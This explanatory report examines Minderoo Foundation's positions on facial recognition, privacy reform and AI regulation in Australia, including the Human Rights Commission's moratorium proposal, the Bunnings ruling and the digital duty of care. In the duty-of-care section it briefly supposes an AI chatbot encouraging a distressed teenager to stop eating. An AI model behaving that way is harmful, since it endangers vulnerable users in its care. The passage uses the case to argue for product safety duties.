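# Minderoo Foundation's positions on facial recognition and AI regulation in Australia

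## Who Minderoo is and how it takes part in technology policy

Minderoo Foundation is an Australian philanthropy that describes itself as one of the largest in the Asia-Pacific region. Nicola Forrest and Andrew Forrest, who built the iron ore company Fortescue, founded it in 2001. Its main fields are communities (especially young children), gender equality and the natural environment, but it has also worked on technology since at least 2019. It funds university research on how digital systems affect people, brings experts and officials together, and publicly argues for binding safeguards on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI).

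### Money and control

In August 2024 Minderoo said its endowment was more than AU$9 billion. The figure appears in Andrew Forrest's biography in a briefing pack for guests at an AI summit. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later released the pack under freedom of information law, in a bundle of emails that begins with a film invitation, Minderoo Foundation's *Mozart's Sister premiere* (2024).

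Minderoo Foundation's *Financial Report 2024/2025* (2025) gives a lower figure, with net assets of AU$8.1 billion at 30 June 2024, about six weeks before the summit. A year later they had fallen to AU$7.1 billion, mostly because the foundation's shareholdings lost value. The biography may date from a time when Fortescue's share price was higher, but that is a guess.

Most of this wealth began as Fortescue shares. According to Minderoo Foundation's *2020 Annual Report* (2020), the Forrests gave AU$520 million that year, which took their total giving past AU$2 billion. They later gave 220 million Fortescue shares, a fifth of their holding, worth nearly AU$5 billion, as the foundation announced in *Andrew and Nicola Forrest donate one-fifth of Fortescue shareholding to philanthropy*. At 30 June 2025, Fortescue shares still made up AU$3.7 billion of the AU$7.0 billion investment pool, and their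 dividends supplied almost three quarters of the year's investment income.

Minderoo spent AU$317.6 million on its causes in the year to June 2025, up from AU$210.1 million the year before, and its board approved a budget of more than AU$400 million for the following year. It is hard to say how much of this goes to AI, because Minderoo breaks down its spending by type of cost (grants, wages and so on), not by cause. The AU$27.1 million listed as "project expenditure" includes campaigning and the analysis of legislation, but it covers every cause and excludes staff wages and grants to outside bodies.

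The Forrests stepped down as the foundation's co-chairs in October 2024 but kept their board seats, according to the Wikipedia article *Minderoo Foundation*. Allan Myers, a barrister who had sat on the board since 2014, took over as chair. John Hartman is chief executive. Tattarang, the family's private investment company, is legally separate from Minderoo, but in 2020 Minderoo said that Tattarang's businesses and the Fortescue dividends supported its philanthropy.

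### From "big tech" to "existential threats"

Minderoo Foundation's web page *Artificial Intelligence* lists the foundation's AI work, with the earliest entry from 2019. That year it backed the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing in starting a "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security. Track II talks are unofficial meetings of experts, which governments are free to ignore. In a mid-2026 piece, *8 things to know about artificial intelligence*, the foundation claims "almost a decade" of work on technology and AI policy. The list goes back only about seven years from then, so the claim is an exaggeration unless the list leaves out earlier work.

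By 2020 Minderoo had a dedicated technology programme, Frontier Technology, which was one of ten initiatives in that year's annual report. The Forrests wrote in their opening address that the threat AI posed to democracy was "still too real". The programme's largest venture was the Tech Impact Network, a group of university centres studying how technology affects society. Minderoo committed AU$20 million to the network. It published this figure in a 2025 version of its *Artificial Intelligence* page but has since removed it.

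Five universities shared the money: Western Australia, Cambridge, Oxford, New York University and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The law school at the University of Western Australia received AU$4.8 million for a Tech & Policy Lab, according to the university's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020). The lab backed three outside projects: one at the University of Sydney on private law remedies, one at the Australian National University on public law protections, and one led by the Australian Academy of Science on data governance and professional sport. A centre at UCLA received 2.9 million dollars, according to UCLA's *Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power*.

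The network's tone was combative. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who directed the Western Australian lab, designed it, and the University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched* lists its three research themes as "tackling lawlessness", "empowering workers" and "reimagining technology". Fiona David, then Minderoo's research chair, said the foundation paid universities directly because it had found "a massive problem of industry capture" in existing work on the ethics of AI, meaning that too much of the research depended on the companies it was about. Her statement survives in Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*, a repost of the launch notice.

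Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) describes a mission "to dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society". Besides its research, Frontier Technology used shareholder resolutions to press technology companies, planned a campaign on protections for whistleblowers, and helped a group of small Australian publishers bargain collectively with Google. The 2022 account has one paragraph on AI, about a project to design an accountability framework against discrimination.

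Minderoo cut about 100 jobs and merged several international offices in an April 2024 restructure, according to Wikipedia. By August of that year, AI was one of its "Impact Missions", which it set up alongside its three main fields to respond quickly to "existential threats and urgent challenges". Its stated goal for AI had become milder: "to mitigate the harmful impacts of AI".

Tim Rutherford, Minderoo's Head of Existential Threats, and Michelle Park, a senior adviser in the same area, attended a meeting in Canberra in May 2026. Minderoo's web pages from that year still list AI under Impact Missions, so it is unclear whether "Existential Threats" is a new name for Impact Missions or a team within it.

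In those job titles, existential risk may not mean human extinction or something close to it, as it usually does in AI safety. When Minderoo's staff summarised the 2024 summit, they described the "existential threat" as AI undermining human values and trust and endangering systems of government and global stability, and did not list extinction.

### Four channels, and what each one proves

Minderoo Foundation's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists the foundation's four roles as partnering, developing, advocating and generating evidence. Sorting the material by who is speaking is more useful for identifying the foundation's position on a law. Minderoo publishes its own statements and submissions, its grantees publish research, and it convenes meetings and writes them up. Andrew Forrest and Tattarang also intervene in debates in their own right.

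The foundation's own statements are the best evidence of its positions. For example, Sam Calabrese, its director of communications and campaigns, signed an article on its website headlined *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026). That was Minderoo's position, at least on that date. But such texts are vague: "guardrails" and "people-centred" rules could mean a licensing regime or a code of conduct. Only a statement that specifies a legal duty and whom it binds makes clear which is meant. Submissions to government inquiries usually have to be that specific.

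The date of a web page also matters, because Minderoo has changed its wording. In 2025 it said it had supported its partners in helping to shape the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the non-binding federal guidance of 2024. In the later version of the same page, it calls the standard "a step toward enforceable national regulation". Only the later wording is a position on binding law.

Minderoo Foundation writes in its 2025 impact report that it commissioned national research on attitudes to AI "to help shape policy". Answers to such opinion polls are the respondents' views, so they are weaker evidence of Minderoo's own positions than the questions it chose to ask and the results it puts in its headlines.

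Research by grantees is easier to mistake for Minderoo's own position. The most important grantee in Australian policy is the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney. Minderoo calls itself the major funder of HTI's programme on how company directors should govern AI. HTI's *Submission to the Privacy Act Review Report consultation* (Farthing, Perry and Santow, 2023), made in March 2023, strongly supported the case for privacy reform. Minderoo's grant is evidence that it thought HTI worth funding, but neither the grant nor the submission commits Minderoo to any particular clause of a privacy bill.

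How far a grant implies agreement depends on what it is for. General support for a research centre implies little. But in 2025 Minderoo listed a partnership with HTI "to develop laws and regulatory capacity to address high-risk AI", which it would be unlikely to fund if it opposed new laws. Some links also go beyond funding. Emma McDonald sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board while she was acting executive director of Impact Missions (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Emma McDonald*). An advisory seat lets a funder give its views, and perhaps gives it some influence, but it doesn't make the centre's findings foundation policy.

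The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is part of the University of Cambridge, and the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab was part of the University of Western Australia. A newspaper that credits one of their reports to "Minderoo" is therefore naming the wrong organisation.

Meetings are the weakest evidence of the foundation's views, though they may be its closest channel to ministers. The August 2024 summit brought 32 experts to Minderoo Station under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Afterwards staff circulated a draft summary of recurring themes and asked guests for corrections. Minderoo had not yet decided what to do with these ideas, and staff said they would work out an internal strategy next.

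Minderoo Foundation held a roundtable at Parliament House on 14 May 2026 as part of its SafeAI campaign. The foundation describes its *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) as a text that "synthesises the views and discussion of the experts convened". On privacy, it writes that participants "discussed" further reform of the Privacy Act, including a right to have personal data erased. This passage alone is not a demand by Minderoo for such a right. It is unknown how many participants agreed, and the passage doesn't show what the three ministers on the attendance list thought of the idea.

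Elsewhere, the document makes claims without attributing them to the participants. It says that public trust in AI "must be a national policy goal" and that Australia needs to win "the right parts" of the AI race. These claims are probably the foundation's own views, although Minderoo could fairly reply that its opening sentence applies to the whole text.

Participants at a Minderoo-hosted event raised the use of creative work to train AI models, which Minderoo notes was "not specifically on the agenda". Later in 2026, Minderoo Foundation took up the issue itself, writing on its website that "a fair and balanced solution matters for Australian artists" and publishing polling that covered copyright. The view can now be attributed to Minderoo, with its website as the source.

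The participants were not wholly independent of their host, either. Of the 26 people on the attendance list, four worked for Minderoo and two were HTI's co-directors, Edward Santow and Nicholas Davis, who facilitated. Six more were ministers, officials or ministerial staff. The other 14 were outsiders, including the economist Rod Sims and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. It is a serious group, but agreement among these experts is partly agreement among Minderoo's partners.

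Andrew Forrest's statements are the hardest to classify as the foundation's or his own. He signed the invitations to the 2024 summit, and in July 2026 he joined a discussion of AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. When Minderoo publishes his words to describe its work, as it does with his slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens", they can be treated as the foundation's. A remark he makes in an interview or a lawsuit is his own unless the foundation adopts it.

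Tattarang's interventions, such as its submission on scam advertising, are not Minderoo's. Minderoo's email footers name the two as separate entities, but their interests can overlap. In 2024 Forrest, through Tattarang, owned Squadron Energy, which Minderoo described as Australia's largest renewable energy developer. One of the seven priority areas in the roundtable report is a strategy for attracting data centres, with renewable energy as a selling point. Neither Forrest nor anyone listed as working for Tattarang attended the roundtable, and the report does not connect the strategy to Squadron, but the overlap is still relevant when weighing that recommendation.

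### How Australia makes technology policy

Submissions matter in federal policy because a department usually publishes a discussion paper with questions or options and lets anyone respond, including companies, charities, academics and other public bodies. The privacy regulator made a submission to the 2023 AI consultation (OAIC, 2023). After a consultation, the department reports, ministers decide what to accept, and any new statute must pass both Houses of Parliament. No department, minister or member of Parliament has to follow a submission.

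Parliament runs inquiries through committees, which take submissions, hold hearings and make recommendations. The government can take more than a year to respond. The Senate set up a committee on adopting AI in March 2024 and received its final report that November, but the government did not table its response until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). On 13 May 2026, the day before Minderoo's roundtable, the Senate referred AI and data centres to a committee (Australian Senate, *Artificial intelligence and data centres*, 2026). *From patchwork to playbook*, by the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), reported that both Houses agreed on 20 August to form a joint committee on AI.

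The Australian Human Rights Commission can only make recommendations, though its national standing can make its reports sound like rulings. It also lodges submissions as other organisations do, including *Safeguarding the Right to Privacy* (2023). Its 2021 report on technology called for a moratorium on some uses of facial recognition, which depended on the government being willing to act.

Four consultations form the background to most of what Minderoo and its grantees have argued:

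- 2018 to 2021: the Human Rights Commission's project on human rights and technology.
- 2020 to 2023: the review of the Privacy Act. The government published the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* (2021) in October 2021 and the final report in February 2023. The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia was on its third submission by then, EFA's *Report on Review of the Privacy Act* (2023). Reform continues, with a draft 2026 bill out for comment in Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform*.
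- 2023 to 2024: the industry department's consultations on safe and responsible AI.
- 2024: the review of the Online Safety Act.

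## Facial recognition: a halt until there is a law

The Australian Human Rights Commission published the final report of its project on human rights and technology in May 2021. The report's most restrictive proposal was that governments pass a law on facial recognition, software that compares a face image with stored images, and ban its use for high-stakes decisions about people until they had done so. Edward Santow led the project as Human Rights Commissioner and later took the idea to HTI, the Sydney institute that Minderoo helps to fund. There is much less to report about Minderoo's own view.

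### What the Commission proposed

*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) recommends that the federal, state and territory governments legislate on facial recognition and other biometric technology, which identifies people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints (Recommendation 19). The law should expressly protect human rights, and governments should consult the community, industry and expert bodies when drafting it. It would cover any decision with a "legal, or similarly significant, effect" on a person, as well as uses that pose a "high risk to human rights", such as policing.

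Recommendation 20 calls for a moratorium with the same threshold, which would end only when the new law took effect. The Commission first called for one in December 2019, according to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition*. That headline mentions only government use, but Recommendation 20 does not exempt companies.

Uses below the threshold would stay legal, subject to existing law. Unlocking a phone is clearly below it. The phone does one-to-one matching, which compares a face with one stored image to confirm that this is the owner. If the match fails, the owner types a passcode. One-to-one matching isn't automatically exempt, though. A face check that wrongly cut someone off from a welfare payment would plausibly have a "similarly significant" effect, and the moratorium would then cover it.

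Police use of facial recognition to match faces in a crowd against a watchlist is clearly above the threshold. This is one-to-many matching, where the software searches a whole database for a face. It is harder and more prone to error than one-to-one matching, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

A shop scanning its customers is the difficult case. It also uses one-to-many matching, typically against a list of people it suspects of theft or violence. Farthing and colleagues worried about this kind of private surveillance, but they gave a café's payment system as an example of lower-risk one-to-many matching. Being turned away from a hardware store might be "similarly significant" to a legal decision if the shop calls the police, but being watched more closely by a guard probably isn't.

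The words "high risk to human rights" could still cover the shop. But elsewhere in the chapter the Commission said the moratorium would apply "only" to decisions affecting legal or similarly significant rights, which seems to drop the "high risk" alternative. A retailer's lawyer could have made a decent argument that Recommendation 20 did not apply to the shop's cameras.

The Commission also proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would advise Parliament, train regulators and issue guidance on AI. Its listed functions don't include licensing or banning facial recognition systems, so it would have supported the new law without enforcing it. (The AI Safety Institute that the government announced in 2025 is a different body.)

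### What Minderoo said

Minderoo is not known to have commented on the Commission's report, though some of its news pages from that period are no longer online. It therefore can't be said to have supported Recommendation 19, Recommendation 20 or the AI Safety Commissioner.

The technology pages of Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) mention neither facial recognition nor the Commission, and the foundation's 2022 account of the programme doesn't mention them either. The 2021 pages mainly cover children's data and whistleblowers. The foundation had paid for research by the advocacy group Reset Australia on how Facebook let advertisers target teenagers, and it had supported a Californian law that limits the use of non-disclosure agreements to silence workers.

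The 2021 pages contain the general principle that responsibility for protecting the public good "lies with strong governing institutions" and not with individuals. Someone who believes this could support either a moratorium or ordinary regulation with no pause.

Minderoo had no visible part in the Commission's project. According to Farthing and colleagues, the four major partners were the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the publisher LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney. Minderoo isn't listed as a submitter in any of the three consultation rounds, although 31 submissions were confidential. Julia Powles of the Western Australian lab and other academics co-signed two submissions in their own names.

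Minderoo's later funding of HTI doesn't settle the matter either. The foundation's 2025 survey on AI, four years after the Commission's report, does mention facial recognition.

### The argument for stopping first

The Commission accepted that regulating a specific technology is usually a bad idea. It made an exception for facial recognition on three grounds, each of which needs separate evidence.

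One objection is that facial recognition makes frequent errors, which affect some groups more than others. Farthing and colleagues cited studies from 2018 and 2019 that found it less accurate for women and for people from minority racial groups. They expected the same for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, because the images developers use for training include few of their faces. This inference is reasonable, but they cited no Australian test of it.

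They also drew on an independent review of trials by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019. The software produced 42 matches. Human operators rejected 16 as not credible, and officers lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 had been misidentified. This is a small sample from one force, but it shows that human review didn't eliminate misidentifications.

The second reason for a halt is mass surveillance, which would be a concern even if the software never made a mistake. People who know that police can identify every face at a protest may decide to stay home. A company or agency can also combine face data with other records to infer details such as someone's health or ethnicity. The Commission feared that Australians would gradually give up their privacy as cameras spread and be unable to get it back.

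In July 2021, Santow warned that Australia was "sliding into mass surveillance" and criticised governments that used the threat of terrorism to pass broad laws which then served other purposes (Crikey, 2021).

The last reason for a halt is a gap in the law. Privacy law generally lets an organisation use biometric data only for the purpose for which it was collected. But a company can get consent to a purpose so vague that it covers almost anything, and some uses need no consent. Meanwhile, agencies had been testing one-to-many systems on real people in policing, education and government services, where the harm from a mistake is hard to undo.

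The Commission's main legal example was a British case involving Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face South Wales Police scanned in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the police had no lawful authority to use the system, because individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to point the cameras. The police had also never checked whether the software was biased.

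Bridges could rely on human rights that bind public authorities throughout the United Kingdom. Australia had no equivalent federal law, though some states and territories had their own. The Commission has long wanted a federal Human Rights Act, as Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias* noted.

Together, these grounds make a good case for a law. Justifying a moratorium also requires showing that the harm done while Parliament drafts the law would outweigh the benefits lost by waiting. The Commission argued that a wrongful arrest or a lost expectation of anonymity is hard to repair later, whereas police can always start using a tool once the rules exist. This argument seems right for routine crowd scanning but is weaker for urgent cases, where waiting can also cause irreversible harm.

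### The case against

Opponents of a halt began with the technology's benefits. Submissions to the Commission described investigators using facial recognition to prosecute child exploitation, fight human trafficking and fraud, and identify people missing after the 2019–20 bushfires. Farthing and colleagues agreed that these aims were legitimate, but Recommendation 20 has no exception for them. This looks like a real flaw in the proposal, though a fixable one, since a government could have exempted searches for missing children, for example, and still halted live scanning of crowds.

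Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Commonwealth Bank and Herbert Smith Freehills (one of the project's own partners) opposed even a limited moratorium. They argued that it would create uncertainty and slow adoption, which would disadvantage Australian citizens and industry. But Microsoft and Amazon had accepted some of the reasoning for a pause elsewhere. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law grounded in human rights. The consultants KPMG doubted that a moratorium would achieve much when the technology was already in use.

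Another objection is that the evidence on errors is old. The studies behind the 2021 report tested systems from the late 2010s, and vendors can fairly argue that a ban shouldn't rest on the failings of software that nobody sells any more. If unequal error rates were the only reason for a moratorium, better software would eventually remove that reason.

But more accurate software helps less than it might seem. Suppose a system wrongly flags only one face in 1,000, and police scan 50,000 people at a stadium, ten of whom are on a watchlist. Even if the system catches all ten, it will also flag about 50 innocent people, so five out of six alerts will be wrong. Who is wrongly flagged depends partly on who is on the watchlist and who is in the crowd, even if the algorithm has no built-in bias, according to the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the Commission quoted. Greater accuracy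 also makes the surveillance problem worse, because it makes the system more useful for tracking people.

The last objection is that existing privacy law is enough. The federal privacy regulator told the Commission that safeguards already applied to facial recognition, though it welcomed consultation on reform. This was hard to judge in 2021 because nobody had properly tested the law against a large private user of the technology, but a test case arose within a year.

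### What happened instead

When the Commission released its report, the Australia Institute published *Majority of Australians Support Limits on Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition Technology*, based on an Essential Research poll of 1,100 people. In the poll, 55% supported a pause on facial recognition until safeguards were in place and 15% opposed one.

The question was broader than Recommendation 20, which would have paused only high-risk uses. The think tank's technology centre had also backed a moratorium in the consultation. Many respondents probably knew little about facial recognition. In Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology*, only one person in twenty felt they knew "a lot" about it.

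No national moratorium followed. Biometric Update reported a similar local measure in Adelaide, where the city council was keeping South Australia's police from using facial recognition until there was a law.

In June 2022 the consumer group CHOICE revealed that Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys were scanning customers' faces in their stores. Only Bunnings, a hardware chain, explained why: "to prevent theft and anti-social behaviour", as Crikey reported. Three quarters of the 1,000 people CHOICE surveyed did not know retailers did this. The Australia Institute responded by again calling for the Commission's moratorium.

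HTI published a model law later that year, co-written by Santow. It would require organisations to assess each use of facial recognition and rate its risk as base-level, elevated or high. Duties would be stricter at each level, and high-risk uses would be illegal by default. The rating would depend on things like where the system operates, how well it performs, whether people can freely refuse and what decisions follow from a match.

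The model law covers facial recognition in shops much more clearly than Recommendation 20 did. In CHOICE's *Push for new law to regulate facial recognition technology in Australia*, Santow said the model law would treat retail use as high-risk and prohibit it unless the regulator granted an exemption. The law would also be permanent, so it would replace the moratorium once Parliament passed it.

CHOICE endorsed the proposal. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law* also endorsed it and urged the Attorney-General to act. The Australian Human Rights Commission gave the proposal "in-principle support" in its response to the government's 2024 proposals on AI guardrails, and said a moratorium was still needed in the meantime.

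The government did not adopt the model law, so the Privacy Act still governed shops' use of facial recognition. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner ruled that Bunnings had interfered with customers' privacy by collecting sensitive information without consent and without properly telling them. Digital Rights Watch's *Ban Facial Recognition* (2025) used the ruling in a campaign to prohibit the technology altogether. In September 2025 the Commissioner made a similar finding against Kmart, which had scanned shoppers to detect refund fraud.

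Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace a regulator's decision with its own. In February 2026 the Tribunal sided with the company on the main point, accepting that an exception in the Privacy Act allowed it to scan faces without consent, given the serious crime and violence in its stores. But the Tribunal upheld the finding that Bunnings had not given customers proper notice.

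The Tribunal did weigh safety against privacy and reach an answer, which gives some support to people who think existing law is enough. But the answer came more than three and a half years after CHOICE's revelations, and it depended on the facts of one retailer's problem with crime, so another shop can't be sure that the same exception would protect it. Under HTI's model law, Bunnings would have had to justify the system to the regulator before switching it on.

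## Privacy law and online safety

The Bunnings case depended on one exception in the Privacy Act, and reform of that Act was one of the more specific topics at Minderoo's Canberra roundtable in May 2026. *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026), Minderoo Foundation's write-up of the meeting, puts a digital duty of care first among seven priorities and further privacy reform second. By December 2026, Parliament had passed a duty of care, and the government had published a draft privacy bill with at least two of the three changes participants had discussed.

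Minderoo's own position is less specific. The foundation itself writes that privacy law was "largely drafted before the internet" and that AI could magnify the gaps, but it attributes the proposed remedies to participants. The first claim is an exaggeration, since Parliament replaced the 1988 Privacy Act's core principles in 2012. There is no known Minderoo submission to the Privacy Act review, or joint letter on it signed by the foundation. HTI, a Minderoo grantee, supported reform in its March 2023 submission, but that does not establish Minderoo's own view.

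In mid-2026 Minderoo Foundation wrote on its website that AI without clear safeguards could "weaken privacy and leave people with little recourse when automated systems cause harm". This suggests that it wants people to have better remedies, but does not indicate which ones.

### Three changes to the Privacy Act

Parliament passed a first round of privacy amendments in late 2024. They gave the privacy regulator new enforcement powers, required some transparency about automated decisions and let individuals sue over serious invasions of privacy, according to Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*. The second round is the draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill, which the government released on 31 August 2026.

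The fair and reasonable test is the most far-reaching of the three changes. At present, an organisation can generally collect the personal information it reasonably needs for its activities and use it for its original purpose. It usually needs consent to collect sensitive information, such as health records, and it can also use information for a new purpose if the person consents. People often give consent by tapping "agree" under terms that few of them read.

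Under the new test, an organisation would have to show that its handling of the information was objectively fair and reasonable, even if the person had consented. According to Ford, the organisation would need to consider how sensitive the information is, what people would reasonably expect, what harm could follow and whether the collection is proportionate to its purpose.

Suppose a weather app records a user's location every few minutes and sells the history to an insurer, as its terms allow. Today the company can cite the user's consent, though the regulator might argue that the consent wasn't properly informed. Under the new test, the company would probably lose even if the user had consented, because a forecast needs only a rough location and few users would expect an insurer to learn which clinics they visit.

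The draft would also make consent harder to obtain. *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels* (Rijo, 2026) explains that consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous, which would rule out most pre-ticked boxes. With some exceptions, businesses would need this consent before disclosing personal information for money or for direct marketing. The weather app would therefore need valid consent to the sale and would still have to pass the fairness test.

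A right of erasure would let people demand that an organisation delete their information. The Act already requires organisations to destroy or de-identify information they no longer need, but largely leaves them to decide when that is. Individuals can ask to see their information and have mistakes corrected, but they have no general right to have accurate information deleted.

A social network can currently keep a user's data for as long as it has a permitted use for it. Under the draft bill, a woman who wrote about an illness on the network as a teenager could request the destruction of her posts and everything inferred from them. The right would apply only to large digital platforms, which according to Rijo means those above a threshold of revenue or users. It probably wouldn't help a shopper who wanted a hardware chain to delete a scan of her face. The roundtable report mentions no such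 limit, so participants may have had a broader right in mind.

AI makes erasure harder. Deleting the woman's posts from a platform's database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and retraining a large model for each request would be impractical.

The government has moved least on the third change, protection against solely automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, the 2024 amendments will require an organisation to state in its privacy policy if it uses software to make decisions that significantly affect people, or to do much of the work behind those decisions. The policy must also list the kinds of personal information involved.

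This would do little for a nurse whose bank's software rejects her car loan application because it treats her irregular shift pay as a sign of insecure work. She could read in the privacy policy that the bank uses software to assess loans, but not why it rejected hers. Her right to correct her records wouldn't help either, because her payslips are accurate and the mistake is in what the software inferred from them.

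The Privacy Act review proposed a right to ask for "meaningful information" about how such decisions are made. The Senate inquiry into AI adoption endorsed the idea in Recommendation 11 of its *Final report*. With that right, the nurse could find out that her pay pattern had counted against her and send the bank her permanent contract, but the bank would not have to reconsider its decision.

Protection against automated decisions could go further and entitle an applicant to have a person decide their application, or it could forbid fully automated refusals. The roundtable report doesn't specify which. The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal and say a human had decided. The review's proposal avoids this by covering "substantially automated" decisions.

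When the government released the draft, its list of main measures in *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's portfolio, 2026) did not include automated decisions. The government is working separately on a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, according to *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Attorney-General's portfolio). That framework might help someone if a computer stopped their welfare payment, but not a customer affected by a bank's automated decision.

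The public had 18 days to comment on the draft, until 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department said the bill "remains subject to further consideration by government", and its commencement dates are blank. By early December, there was no sign that the government had introduced the bill to Parliament.

### The digital duty of care

Australia's older online safety rules mostly deal with harmful material after it appears. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, a person can complain about an intimate image posted without consent, for example, and the eSafety Commissioner can order the service to remove it. Removal can help the person pictured a great deal, but it does not change the features that spread the image and would spread others like it.

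The Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, places a duty of care on the service itself that applies before anyone complains. Platforms must assess their risks in writing every year and flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. Users will also be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to Smalley (2026) in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

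If an AI chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to stop eating, there may be no public post to report. Nobody else sees the conversation, and deleting the transcript would do little good because the next user will get different words. Under a duty of care, the company would be expected to foresee this kind of conversation, test for it and change the product. The new Act covers chatbots as well as games and apps, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

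Removal notices will continue alongside the digital duty of care, and people will still need them to get a particular image taken down quickly. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), shows that the bill also dealt with removal notices for fake nude images, cyberbullying and abuse of adults.

Minderoo writes that the government's earlier decision to back a duty of care and stronger penalties "marked significant progress". The participants discussed going further, with a "civil right of action" against large platforms, including AI chatbot providers, that breach their duties.

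A regulator chooses which breaches to pursue, and any fine goes to the government. With a right of action, the family of a teenager allegedly harmed by a chatbot could sue the company for compensation themselves. They could also seek internal documents that a regulator had never requested. They would still have to prove that the company breached its duty and that the breach caused the harm, which could be difficult if the teenager was already ill.

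It is unclear whether the new Act gives individuals this right. News reports on its passage mention fines but not private lawsuits. Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who negotiated her party's support for the bill, told technology companies to make their platforms safe "or we will see you in court", but she could equally have meant a case brought by the regulator.

### Andrew Forrest against Meta

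Scammers have used Forrest's likeness in Facebook advertisements for fake cryptocurrency investments, which gives him a personal reason to want platforms to be liable. He brought his lawsuits against Meta, Facebook's owner, in his own right, and Tattarang made the 2024 submission on scam advertisements. Neither the lawsuits nor the submission is evidence of Minderoo's views, though the roundtable's interest in lawsuits against platforms is consistent with Forrest's.

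In 2022 he began a private criminal prosecution of the company in Western Australia, but federal prosecutors dropped it in April 2024, citing insufficient evidence. His civil case in California has gone better.

Meta's main defence in Forrest's US lawsuit is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Forrest argues that Meta actively modifies the advertisements it distributes and profits from them, so it shares responsibility for the fraudulent content. In 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the suit. He let Forrest try to prove that Meta had been negligent in allowing the advertisements, according to Stempel's *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest’s US lawsuit*.

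Forrest's theory depends on what Meta's systems did to the advertisements, and much of that evidence is gone. On 10 August 2026 Pitts sanctioned Meta for destroying essential data or allowing it to disappear. Meta said it had needed two years to discover that its systems held the data, which the judge called "simply not credible". It also argued that it had never possessed the finished advertisements because users' devices assemble them. Pitts rejected this too, relying on testimony from a Meta engineer, as Ensegundos' *Sancionan a Meta por destrucción de pruebas en un juicio* (2026) reports.

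The judge found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm. Meta had been required to preserve evidence since 2019, when Forrest's lawyers put it on notice, according to Cyber Daily. One of the two sanctions bars the company from arguing that Forrest could prove wrongdoing only with access to Meta's data.

The ruling doesn't decide whether Meta is liable for the scams. Meta can still ask Pitts to end the case under Section 230, and if that fails, a jury would hear it.

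The case is a good argument for letting individuals sue, because it has brought out facts about Meta's systems that a complaint to Facebook would not have. But such a right may be of little use to most people. Unlike Forrest, someone who has lost AU$20,000 to one of these advertisements usually can't pay for years of litigation. That person might get more from the dispute resolution scheme in the Scams Prevention Framework, the other measure the roundtable discussed building on. The framework is a separate Australian law that puts duties on banks, telecommunications companies and some digital platforms.

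### Cost, overlap and free speech

In a 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, opposed a right of erasure. It said the right would impose a high compliance burden, according to the law firm JWS (2025). It also wanted to let organisations meet their privacy obligations by achieving good outcomes instead of following detailed rules.

Deleting people's data on request is a burden because a company may hold one person's data in dozens of systems and backups, and it has to check who is asking before it deletes anything. The government's draft avoids much of this problem by limiting the right to deletion to large platforms, which can afford the staff and software. As a result, people get no new right against the many smaller companies that hold their data.

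The fair and reasonable test is a greater concern for small businesses than for large ones, because a vague standard is harder to apply without a legal department. The Privacy Act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of AU$3 million or less, so the test would not apply to them unless Parliament narrowed that exemption, as the Privacy Act review proposed. Businesses just above that threshold would need clear guidance from the regulator, ideally with worked examples, before the test took effect.

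Overlap between the laws is a stronger objection. A scam advertisement that uses stolen personal information could involve the Privacy Act, the duty of care and the Scams Prevention Framework, which have different regulators and tests. The laws protect against different things, so one can't simply replace the others. But making a platform write three risk assessments of the same advertising system would not make anyone safer, and a right to sue would also involve the courts. Regulators could at least agree to accept one shared assessment. The Senate committee's report has a section on concerns about the regulatory burden of risk assessments, so legislators were aware of part of the problem.

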